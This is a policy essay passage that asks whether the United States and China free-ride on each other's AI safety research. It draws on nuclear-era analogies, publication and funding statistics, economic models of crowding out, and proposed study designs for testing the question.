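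Buchanan hoped that rules and institutions could supply the resolve that individuals lacked. The Non-Proliferation Treaty had something like this effect in Pakistan's case, since an American official who wanted to share nuclear weapon locks could not simply decide to do so. A law banning the export of certain AI safety methods would likewise make a refusal to share them more believable, but it would be just as hard to set aside in an emergency. The leader could instead make sharing conditional on the rival's behavior. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) models such a bargain, in which a trailing state gives up a dangerous technology in return for some of the leader's discoveries.

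The scope can include an end date for sharing, as Congress tried to set for Russia. *Delay and Deadlines* (Campbell, Ederer and Spinnewijn, 2014) finds that partners in a joint project free-ride on each other while the deadline is far away. When it is close, partners who have succeeded hide their success so that the others keep working. An end date might therefore push a rival to build its own program, but each side might start holding back results in the last months.

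The leader can also share tools that the rival can use only after doing work of its own. Suppose the leader has done 2.30 units of research and the rival can use the findings only in proportion to its own research, as in the earlier illustration of learning with b at 0.5. The rival then does 1.43 units, and its risk falls to 4.6%. If it could use all the findings without effort, it would do no research and its risk would be 10%. The Soviet Union got this kind of help when it learned how American locks worked but received none. But a rival that lacks the staff or computing power to do the work gets almost no protection, and the leader will then be tempted to send its own experts to do it. The work also trains the rival's engineers, who may use what they learn to build more capable systems.

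Contact between experts may be useful even when they share no findings. RAND concludes from the case of permissive action links that a record of meetings between specialists can make later cooperation possible. Meetings without shared findings give a rival little reason to cut its own research, but they also do little to make its systems safer right away.

The leader can also share only past results, which keeps the rival investing if the results are old enough. In the waiting-game example, where a method costs 5 to find and going without it costs 1 a year, a rival will wait for a release that is less than five years away and do its own research if the release is later than that. Occasional, unannounced releases work better than a regular schedule because the rival can't plan around them. With a long delay, both states do the research to find the same method, and a rival that waits anyway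 has unsafe systems for years. AI also moves so fast that a five-year-old method may no longer work on the newest models.

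## Whether states free-ride on AI safety research today

The nuclear cases don't show whether help leads a recipient to cut its own effort, because governments keep the relevant budgets secret. AI safety research is easier to observe because universities publish papers, companies announce new safety teams, and some governments publish the budgets of their AI institutes. But detecting free-riding from this evidence requires knowing what pattern to look for.

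### The pattern to look for

An observer can detect free-riding only when the amount of foreign research a state can use rises while its concern about the danger and its position in the race stay the same. The earlier illustrations suggest that the state would then do one unit less of its own research for each extra unit it can use from abroad, if learning takes no effort and all harm stays at home. It would do about half a unit less if it has to do research in order to learn and its stakes are high.

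Rising spending does not rule out free-riding. Suppose two identical states can each use half of the other's findings, and an accident harms only the state where it occurs. An alarming incident then doubles the cost of an accident from 10 to 20 times that of a unit of research. Each state raises its research from 1.54 to 2.00 units, a 30% increase, but each would do 3.00 units if neither could use the other's findings.

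Low spending on safety research does not prove that a state is free-riding. The state may not be very concerned about AI risk, or it may be racing its rivals. It may have the money but too few researchers who can do the work. It may also do a good deal of safety research in secret, so its effort looks smaller than it is.

### How much safety research each country publishes

The broadest counts come from the Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO) at Georgetown University, which trained a machine learning model to identify AI safety articles in a large scholarly database. ETO's definition includes almost anything commonly linked to AI safety or security, but its counts cover only articles with English titles and abstracts. ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* estimated that researchers released about 45,000 such articles between 2018 and 2023, around 2% of all AI research. ETO's *AI safety*, a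 page of statistics, covers 2019 to 2024.

| Articles counted | Period | With an author at an American organization | With an author at a Chinese organization |
|---|---|---|---|
| All AI safety articles | 2018–2023 | 30% | 12% |
| The most cited 10% from each year | 2018–2023 | 44% | 18% |
| All AI safety articles | 2019–2024 | 21% (11,829) | 12% (6,772) |

The first and last rows do not show an American decline. Thirty percent of 45,000 articles is about 13,500, which is more than the American total for the later period. The later total should be larger because the field was growing, so ETO has probably changed its data or its method.

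According to ETO, American output of AI safety research grew by 66% between 2019 and 2024, while Chinese output grew by 365%. China's growth would be surprising if it were leaving the work to the United States, though it started from a much lower level and its concern about AI may have grown over the same years.

Safety still seems to make up a smaller share of AI research in China than in the United States. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) ranks China first in the number of AI publications and in its share of citations, while the United States leads in safety. A country that free-rides would show such a gap, but so would one that started safety research late or publishes much of it in Chinese.

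Concordia AI, a Beijing-based AI safety organization, uses a narrower definition. It counts technical papers on the safety of the most advanced models, such as work on making a model forget dangerous knowledge or on testing it for power-seeking. Concordia AI's *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024) found nearly 15 Chinese papers a month. The 2026 edition found around 36 in June 2025 and 57 in April 2026, according to EconoTimes' *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear* (2026). The number of key research groups rose from 11 to 28, and 20 of the 28 are at universities. The 2024 figure is a six-month average while the later ones are for single months, and the definition may have changed, but these differences probably don't explain a nearly fourfold rise.

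Counts of safety research depend heavily on the definition used. ETO's broad definition gives an average of about 94 Chinese articles a month from 2019 to 2024, well above what Concordia AI found in spring 2026, when the field was much busier. A comparison between two countries therefore has to use the same definition for both. The essay *How much of ML research is about AI safety*, which used a language model to classify every paper accepted at three leading machine learning conferences, put safety's share at 0.3% in 2019 and 8.3% in 2026. Counts of papers also miss any research that companies withhold.

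### Who pays for it

Free-riding by a state is a decision about money, and a list of papers rarely shows whose money it was.

Britain has funded AI safety more generously than most governments. Its AI Security Institute had a budget of about £66 million a year in 2025. The US Congress allowed up to $10 million in 2024 for the American counterpart, since renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Canada set aside C$50 million over five years. China's counterpart, launched in February 2025, is a network of existing institutions that includes Tsinghua University and Shanghai AI Lab, so its spending is hard to separate from theirs.

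Olson and Zeckhauser's theory of alliances implies that the United States would outspend Britain on AI safety if a country's stake in it grew with the size of its economy. But Britain's AI safety institute has a larger budget than its American counterpart. One possible reason is that the British government was more worried, which would make Britain the "large" party in Olson and Zeckhauser's terms. Another is that the comparison leaves out a lot of American spending, including National Science Foundation grants, defense department research and, above all, companies' spending on their own safety teams. Much of the institutes' work is also testing, which applies safety knowledge as well as producing it.

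Military figures are scarcer. In 2022 the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center announced agreements that let defense agencies buy up to $249 million of testing and evaluation services for AI. Actual spending may have been lower, and checking whether a system meets its requirements may teach a contractor little about how to make other systems safer. China's military spending on such work is secret.

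Chinese AI companies employ few safety researchers. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, set up an Alignment & Preparedness team in October 2026 and began recruiting 10 researchers worldwide, according to AsiaOne's *China's ByteDance sets up AI safety team, launches global hiring drive* (2026). Yicai Global's *ByteDance's Seed to Form New Unit to Tackle Advanced AI Risks* (2026) repeats a Chinese report that no other leading Chinese laboratory had such a department. CMLKevin and Sun (2026), in *RL Reward-Hack Auditing for Chinese AI Safety*, estimate that the main Chinese AI companies each have only 5 to 10 people working on alignment and harm reduction. They run a Chinese AI safety community and were looking for partners and donors, so they had some reason to stress the shortage. If they are right, ByteDance's 10 hires would be a large addition.

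Philanthropy widens the gap between the United States and China. In early 2025, Open Philanthropy, an American foundation since renamed Coefficient Giving, expected to spend about $40 million on technical safety research within five months. EconoTimes quotes the writer Nick Corvino as saying that independent safety researchers in China have "basically no money". Chinese donors gave 14.6 billion yuan to scientific research in 2023, but nobody has separated out the part for AI safety. Foreign foundations cannot easily fill the gap, because Chinese law requires them either to register an office or to work through a Chinese partner and send the money to the partner's bank account.

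These sums do not add up to a total for either country, because they come from different years, they mix research with testing, and the largest item, company spending, is mostly unpublished.

### Other reasons for low spending

There is some evidence for each of the four rival explanations, at least in China.

Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* describes a report from a major state-affiliated think tank that ranked loss of control of very advanced AI as a medium-to-low priority for governance because it seemed unlikely in the near term. But Chinese views may be changing. By September 2026, a headline in the newsletter reported that China's AI regulator had flagged loss of control and the use of AI in biology as risks.

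The American and Chinese governments are racing each other on AI. *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* (Lee, 2026) notes that neither agreed to slow anything down at the September summit in Washington. Trump said afterward that he still meant to outpace China, and Beijing's foreign ministry had dismissed American calls for a slowdown as "fearmongering". Companies face the same pressure. Employees of Chinese laboratories told CMLKevin and Sun that project leaders want senior researchers working on capabilities, and that people widely see delay as too damaging.

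CMLKevin and Sun also describe a shortage of people, and ByteDance's decision to recruit worldwide fits that. It can be hard to tell from outside whether a company is short of staff or racing. One difference is that when more trained researchers become available, a company short of safety staff will hire them for safety work, while a racing company will put them on its next model.

Secrecy is the hardest factor to assess. Stanford HAI finds that the most capable AI systems are the least transparent, and that developers increasingly withhold training code and other details. A safety method that a company uses in training may never appear in any count of safety research.

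CMLKevin and Sun heard that safety teams were small because companies wanted to avoid delays and put capability work first. They do not report anyone saying that Western findings made a larger team unnecessary. This is only weak evidence against free-riding, because their post is short and a company that relied on others' research might not describe it that way.

### Safety methods that cross the border

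The first premise of the free-riding argument, that a rival can obtain and use safety knowledge, is easier to check because developers often name their methods in technical reports.

DeepSeek, a leading Chinese AI company, reported in December 2024 that it had used constitutional AI to train its V3 model. Anthropic published this method in 2022 as a way to make models less harmful. A model judges answers against written principles, and the developer trains on those judgments. DeepSeek used V3's own judgments as feedback on a broad range of answers, so the method served usefulness at least as much as safety. To test the safety of its later R1 model, DeepSeek used prompts that Anthropic had collected from people trying to provoke harmful answers, along with HarmBench, a test built mainly by American researchers. Alibaba trained its Qwen2 models with direct preference optimization, a simpler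 alternative to RLHF developed at Stanford.

Transfers in the other direction more often involve data and models. IBM tested Granite Guardian, a model that flags harmful content, on BeaverTails and SafeRLHF, two collections of rated answers from researchers at Peking University. Researchers in an Anthropic program looked inside open models from Alibaba and Meta for patterns that correspond to traits such as flattery. Hugging Face also used a Chinese model to defend itself against a hack.

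These cases show that β is above 0 in both directions for published work, but not that anyone did less research as a result. If Anthropic had kept constitutional AI private, DeepSeek might have developed something like it or gone without. The examples also come from companies that chose to disclose their methods, so they can't show how common such borrowing is.

A Chinese study points to duplication of Western safety research more than free-riding on it. Shanghai AI Lab, a government-backed institute, tested about 20 Chinese and Western models and produced a safety assessment of roughly 100 pages. The newsletter Import AI found the assessment's conclusions similar to those of Western laboratories. If the institute had been content to rely on Western testing, it would not have repeated so much of it, although it could not count on anyone else to test the Chinese models.

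Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26* reports that the head of that laboratory, Zhou Bowen, has since called for exploring mutual international recognition of evaluation results, which could avoid such repetition. If China and the United States accepted each other's tests of a model, each could skip some of its own. That would save money, and it would also let each side leave the testing to the other.

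Governments may also restrict AI exports. China introduced new export controls on AI in the fall of 2026, though Concordia AI expects Chinese companies will still be able to release open models.

### When safety pays for itself

A company may invest in safety for its own benefit alone if that benefit is large enough. Tsoy's model of companies that build on a shared language model shows how strong this motive can be, and its limits.

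Tsoy's example is a group of travel agencies that use the same model for customer service. The chatbot sometimes gives unqualified legal advice about cancellations, which damages the agency's reputation. The model's supplier first decides how much safety training to do, then negotiates an access fee with each agency. Each agency can add safety training of its own before the agencies compete for customers. The cost of each sale to an agency is

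cost = a + h / D^s

where a is the cost if safety training were perfect, h is the size of the penalty for unsafe behavior, s is how quickly training reduces that penalty, and D is the effective amount of safety data behind the agency's chatbot. That amount is

D = k + (n + 1)^u

where k is the number of training examples the agency collects and n is the number the supplier collects. The exponent u discounts the supplier's examples, which are less relevant to travel. If u is 0.5, then 9,999 examples from the supplier do as much for an agency as 100 of its own.

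An agency whose chatbot makes fewer mistakes has lower costs and takes customers from the others. Winning those customers benefits the agency but not the industry as a whole, so agencies generally spend more on safety than is best for the industry. The supplier may do too little training, because its fees return only part of what that training is worth to the agencies.

The equation for D also allows the agencies to free-ride. If the fee is a flat subscription, an agency's best value of D does not depend on who collected the data. An agency that wants a D of 500 collects about 500 examples if the supplier collects none, and 400 if the supplier's work is worth 100. The supplier's training crowds out the agency's one for one, even though competition has raised the amount of safety the agency wants. Crowding out can therefore happen even when spending is not too low.

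Rival states resemble the agencies when their companies train models for the same customers, and a state resembles the supplier when one of its companies releases an open model that the rival's companies adapt. The developer of an open model collects no access fee, so it probably gets back even less of the value of its safety training than Tsoy's supplier does.

Tsoy's analysis covers lower-impact errors but not catastrophic risks, so it offers limited reassurance. A travel agency can see the customers it loses to a bad chatbot, but nobody earns much by preventing a disaster that has never happened. Tests of leading models suggest the same division. In May 2026, Concordia AI reported that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control had stagnated. Companies may work on misuse because it can embarrass them now, although loss of control may also be harder to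 prevent.

Because companies themselves gain from safety work, public budgets are also a poor measure of a state's effort. In Tsoy's model, a rule that sets a minimum level of safety leads companies to invest more, so a government can get safety work done without paying for it. If the rule is too strict, it cuts profits, and companies may adopt AI more slowly or the supplier may leave the market.

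### Pooled money and joint work

Some governments already share the cost of safety research, but the United States and China do not share it with each other.

The clearest example is the Alignment Project, which the UK AI Security Institute launched in July 2025 with about £15 million to fund research on keeping advanced AI under human control. Its partners included Canada's AI safety institute, Anthropic, Amazon Web Services and the American philanthropy Schmidt Sciences. After OpenAI and others added money, the fund passed £27 million in February 2026. Each partner decides how much to contribute, so the fund lacks the matching rule that, in the theory of joint research, removes the incentive to free-ride. China's government is not a partner but can still read whatever the grant holders publish.

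Members of the international network of AI safety institutes, founded in November 2024, share work more than money. The first members were Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. They have run joint tests in which each institute evaluates the same models, partly to learn how much results depend on who runs the test. One round covered ten languages, including Mandarin, but China did not take part.

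Chinese experts do help set priorities and summarize evidence. In April 2025, more than 100 people from 11 countries, including researchers from American AI companies and Tsinghua University, met in Singapore and drew up the Singapore Consensus, a list of priorities for safety research. It argues that competitors have a common interest in some kinds of safety research, but it does not commit anyone to funding any.

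The 2026 *International AI Safety Report* is similar. Bengio and colleagues list China but not the United States among the countries that nominated members of its expert panel. Two Tsinghua professors were among the senior advisers, and many of the writers work at American universities. The companies that reviewed drafts included Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI but no Chinese developer. Such a report raises β by making other people's research easier to find and understand, but it funds no new research.

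Direct talks between the two governments have moved quickly in 2026. According to Concordia AI's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* (2026), an agreement during Trump's visit to China in May promised to end a two-year freeze. The first dialogue took place in September as part of trade talks, as China's commerce ministry announced in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). After the Washington summit later that month, both governments promised to exchange views on the risks and benefits of AI. The passages on this exchange and on the incident channel quoted in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) do not promise joint research.

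The agenda of the U.S.-China dialogue could still move closer to research. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on November 10 that the dialogue would cover how to assess advanced models before deployment and how to maintain human oversight (EconoTimes, *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models*, 2026). A week later, the next round had not yet taken place, and public statements did not explain who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert (EconoTimes, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*, 2026). On November 19, Trump rejected global regulation of AI, while Xi called for cooperation on safety (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026).

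These exchanges bear on the fifth premise, that each side, when setting its budget, expects to get the other's findings. Officials in Washington and Beijing have little reason so far to expect research results through diplomatic channels, and much better reason to expect them from published papers and open models.

### How to test for free-riding

Foreign findings replace a state's own research more easily in some areas than in others. A convincing test of free-riding would therefore compare an area in which foreign findings suddenly became usable with one in which they did not, in the same country and over the same years. Concern about AI, pressure to race and a general shortage of researchers affect a country's safety research as a whole, but a new foreign method mainly affects the area it belongs to.

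Suppose American laboratories release a large set of dangerous-capability tests that Chinese evaluators can run immediately, and nothing similar happens in interpretability. The figures below are invented and use the same units for spending and usable findings.

| Area | Change in usable American findings | Chinese spending before | Chinese spending after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous-capability tests | +10 | 20 | 24 |
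| Interpretability | 0 | 20 | 30 |

If Chinese spending on tests would otherwise have grown as much as spending on interpretability, it would have reached 30. The new findings then crowded out 6 units of spending, or 0.6 for each usable unit, which is close to the half unit in the illustration where learning takes work. A simple before-and-after comparison would find no free-riding, because spending rose in both areas.

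China may also have moved money from one area to the other. Without the American tests, it might have spent 27 units on each, for the same total of 54. Then the release changed what China studied but not how much it spent, which is a sensible response that leaves no one worse off. The study would also need to track total safety spending and compare it with spending in countries whose developers could not use the tests, perhaps because they had no comparable models.

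Governments may cut research before a release they expect, so the best events to study would be surprises, such as a company publishing a method it had kept private or a government suddenly restricting the export of safety tools. A restriction is especially useful because, if states free-ride, the country losing access should do more of its own research. China's new export controls might provide such a case if they cover safety methods that American developers rely on.

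A research funder could also create the variation on purpose. The Alignment Project, for instance, could randomly choose which of its finished studies to release now and which to release in six months, and announce half of the dates in advance. If laboratories elsewhere cut back on a topic after a release, that would suggest crowding out. If they cut back after only an announcement, that would be direct evidence for the fifth premise. However, a few dozen studies may be too few to detect a modest response, and holding back a useful safety method would delay its benefits.

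A study should measure money and staff in each area, since counts of papers would fall if a laboratory merely became more secretive. Grant databases and job postings would cover universities and some companies. Repeated surveys of officials could show whether a release had also changed how dangerous they thought AI was, as a new test that reveals an alarming capability might well do. These methods would not cover military research, so a government that cut its civilian safety budget and raised a secret military one would look like a free-rider.
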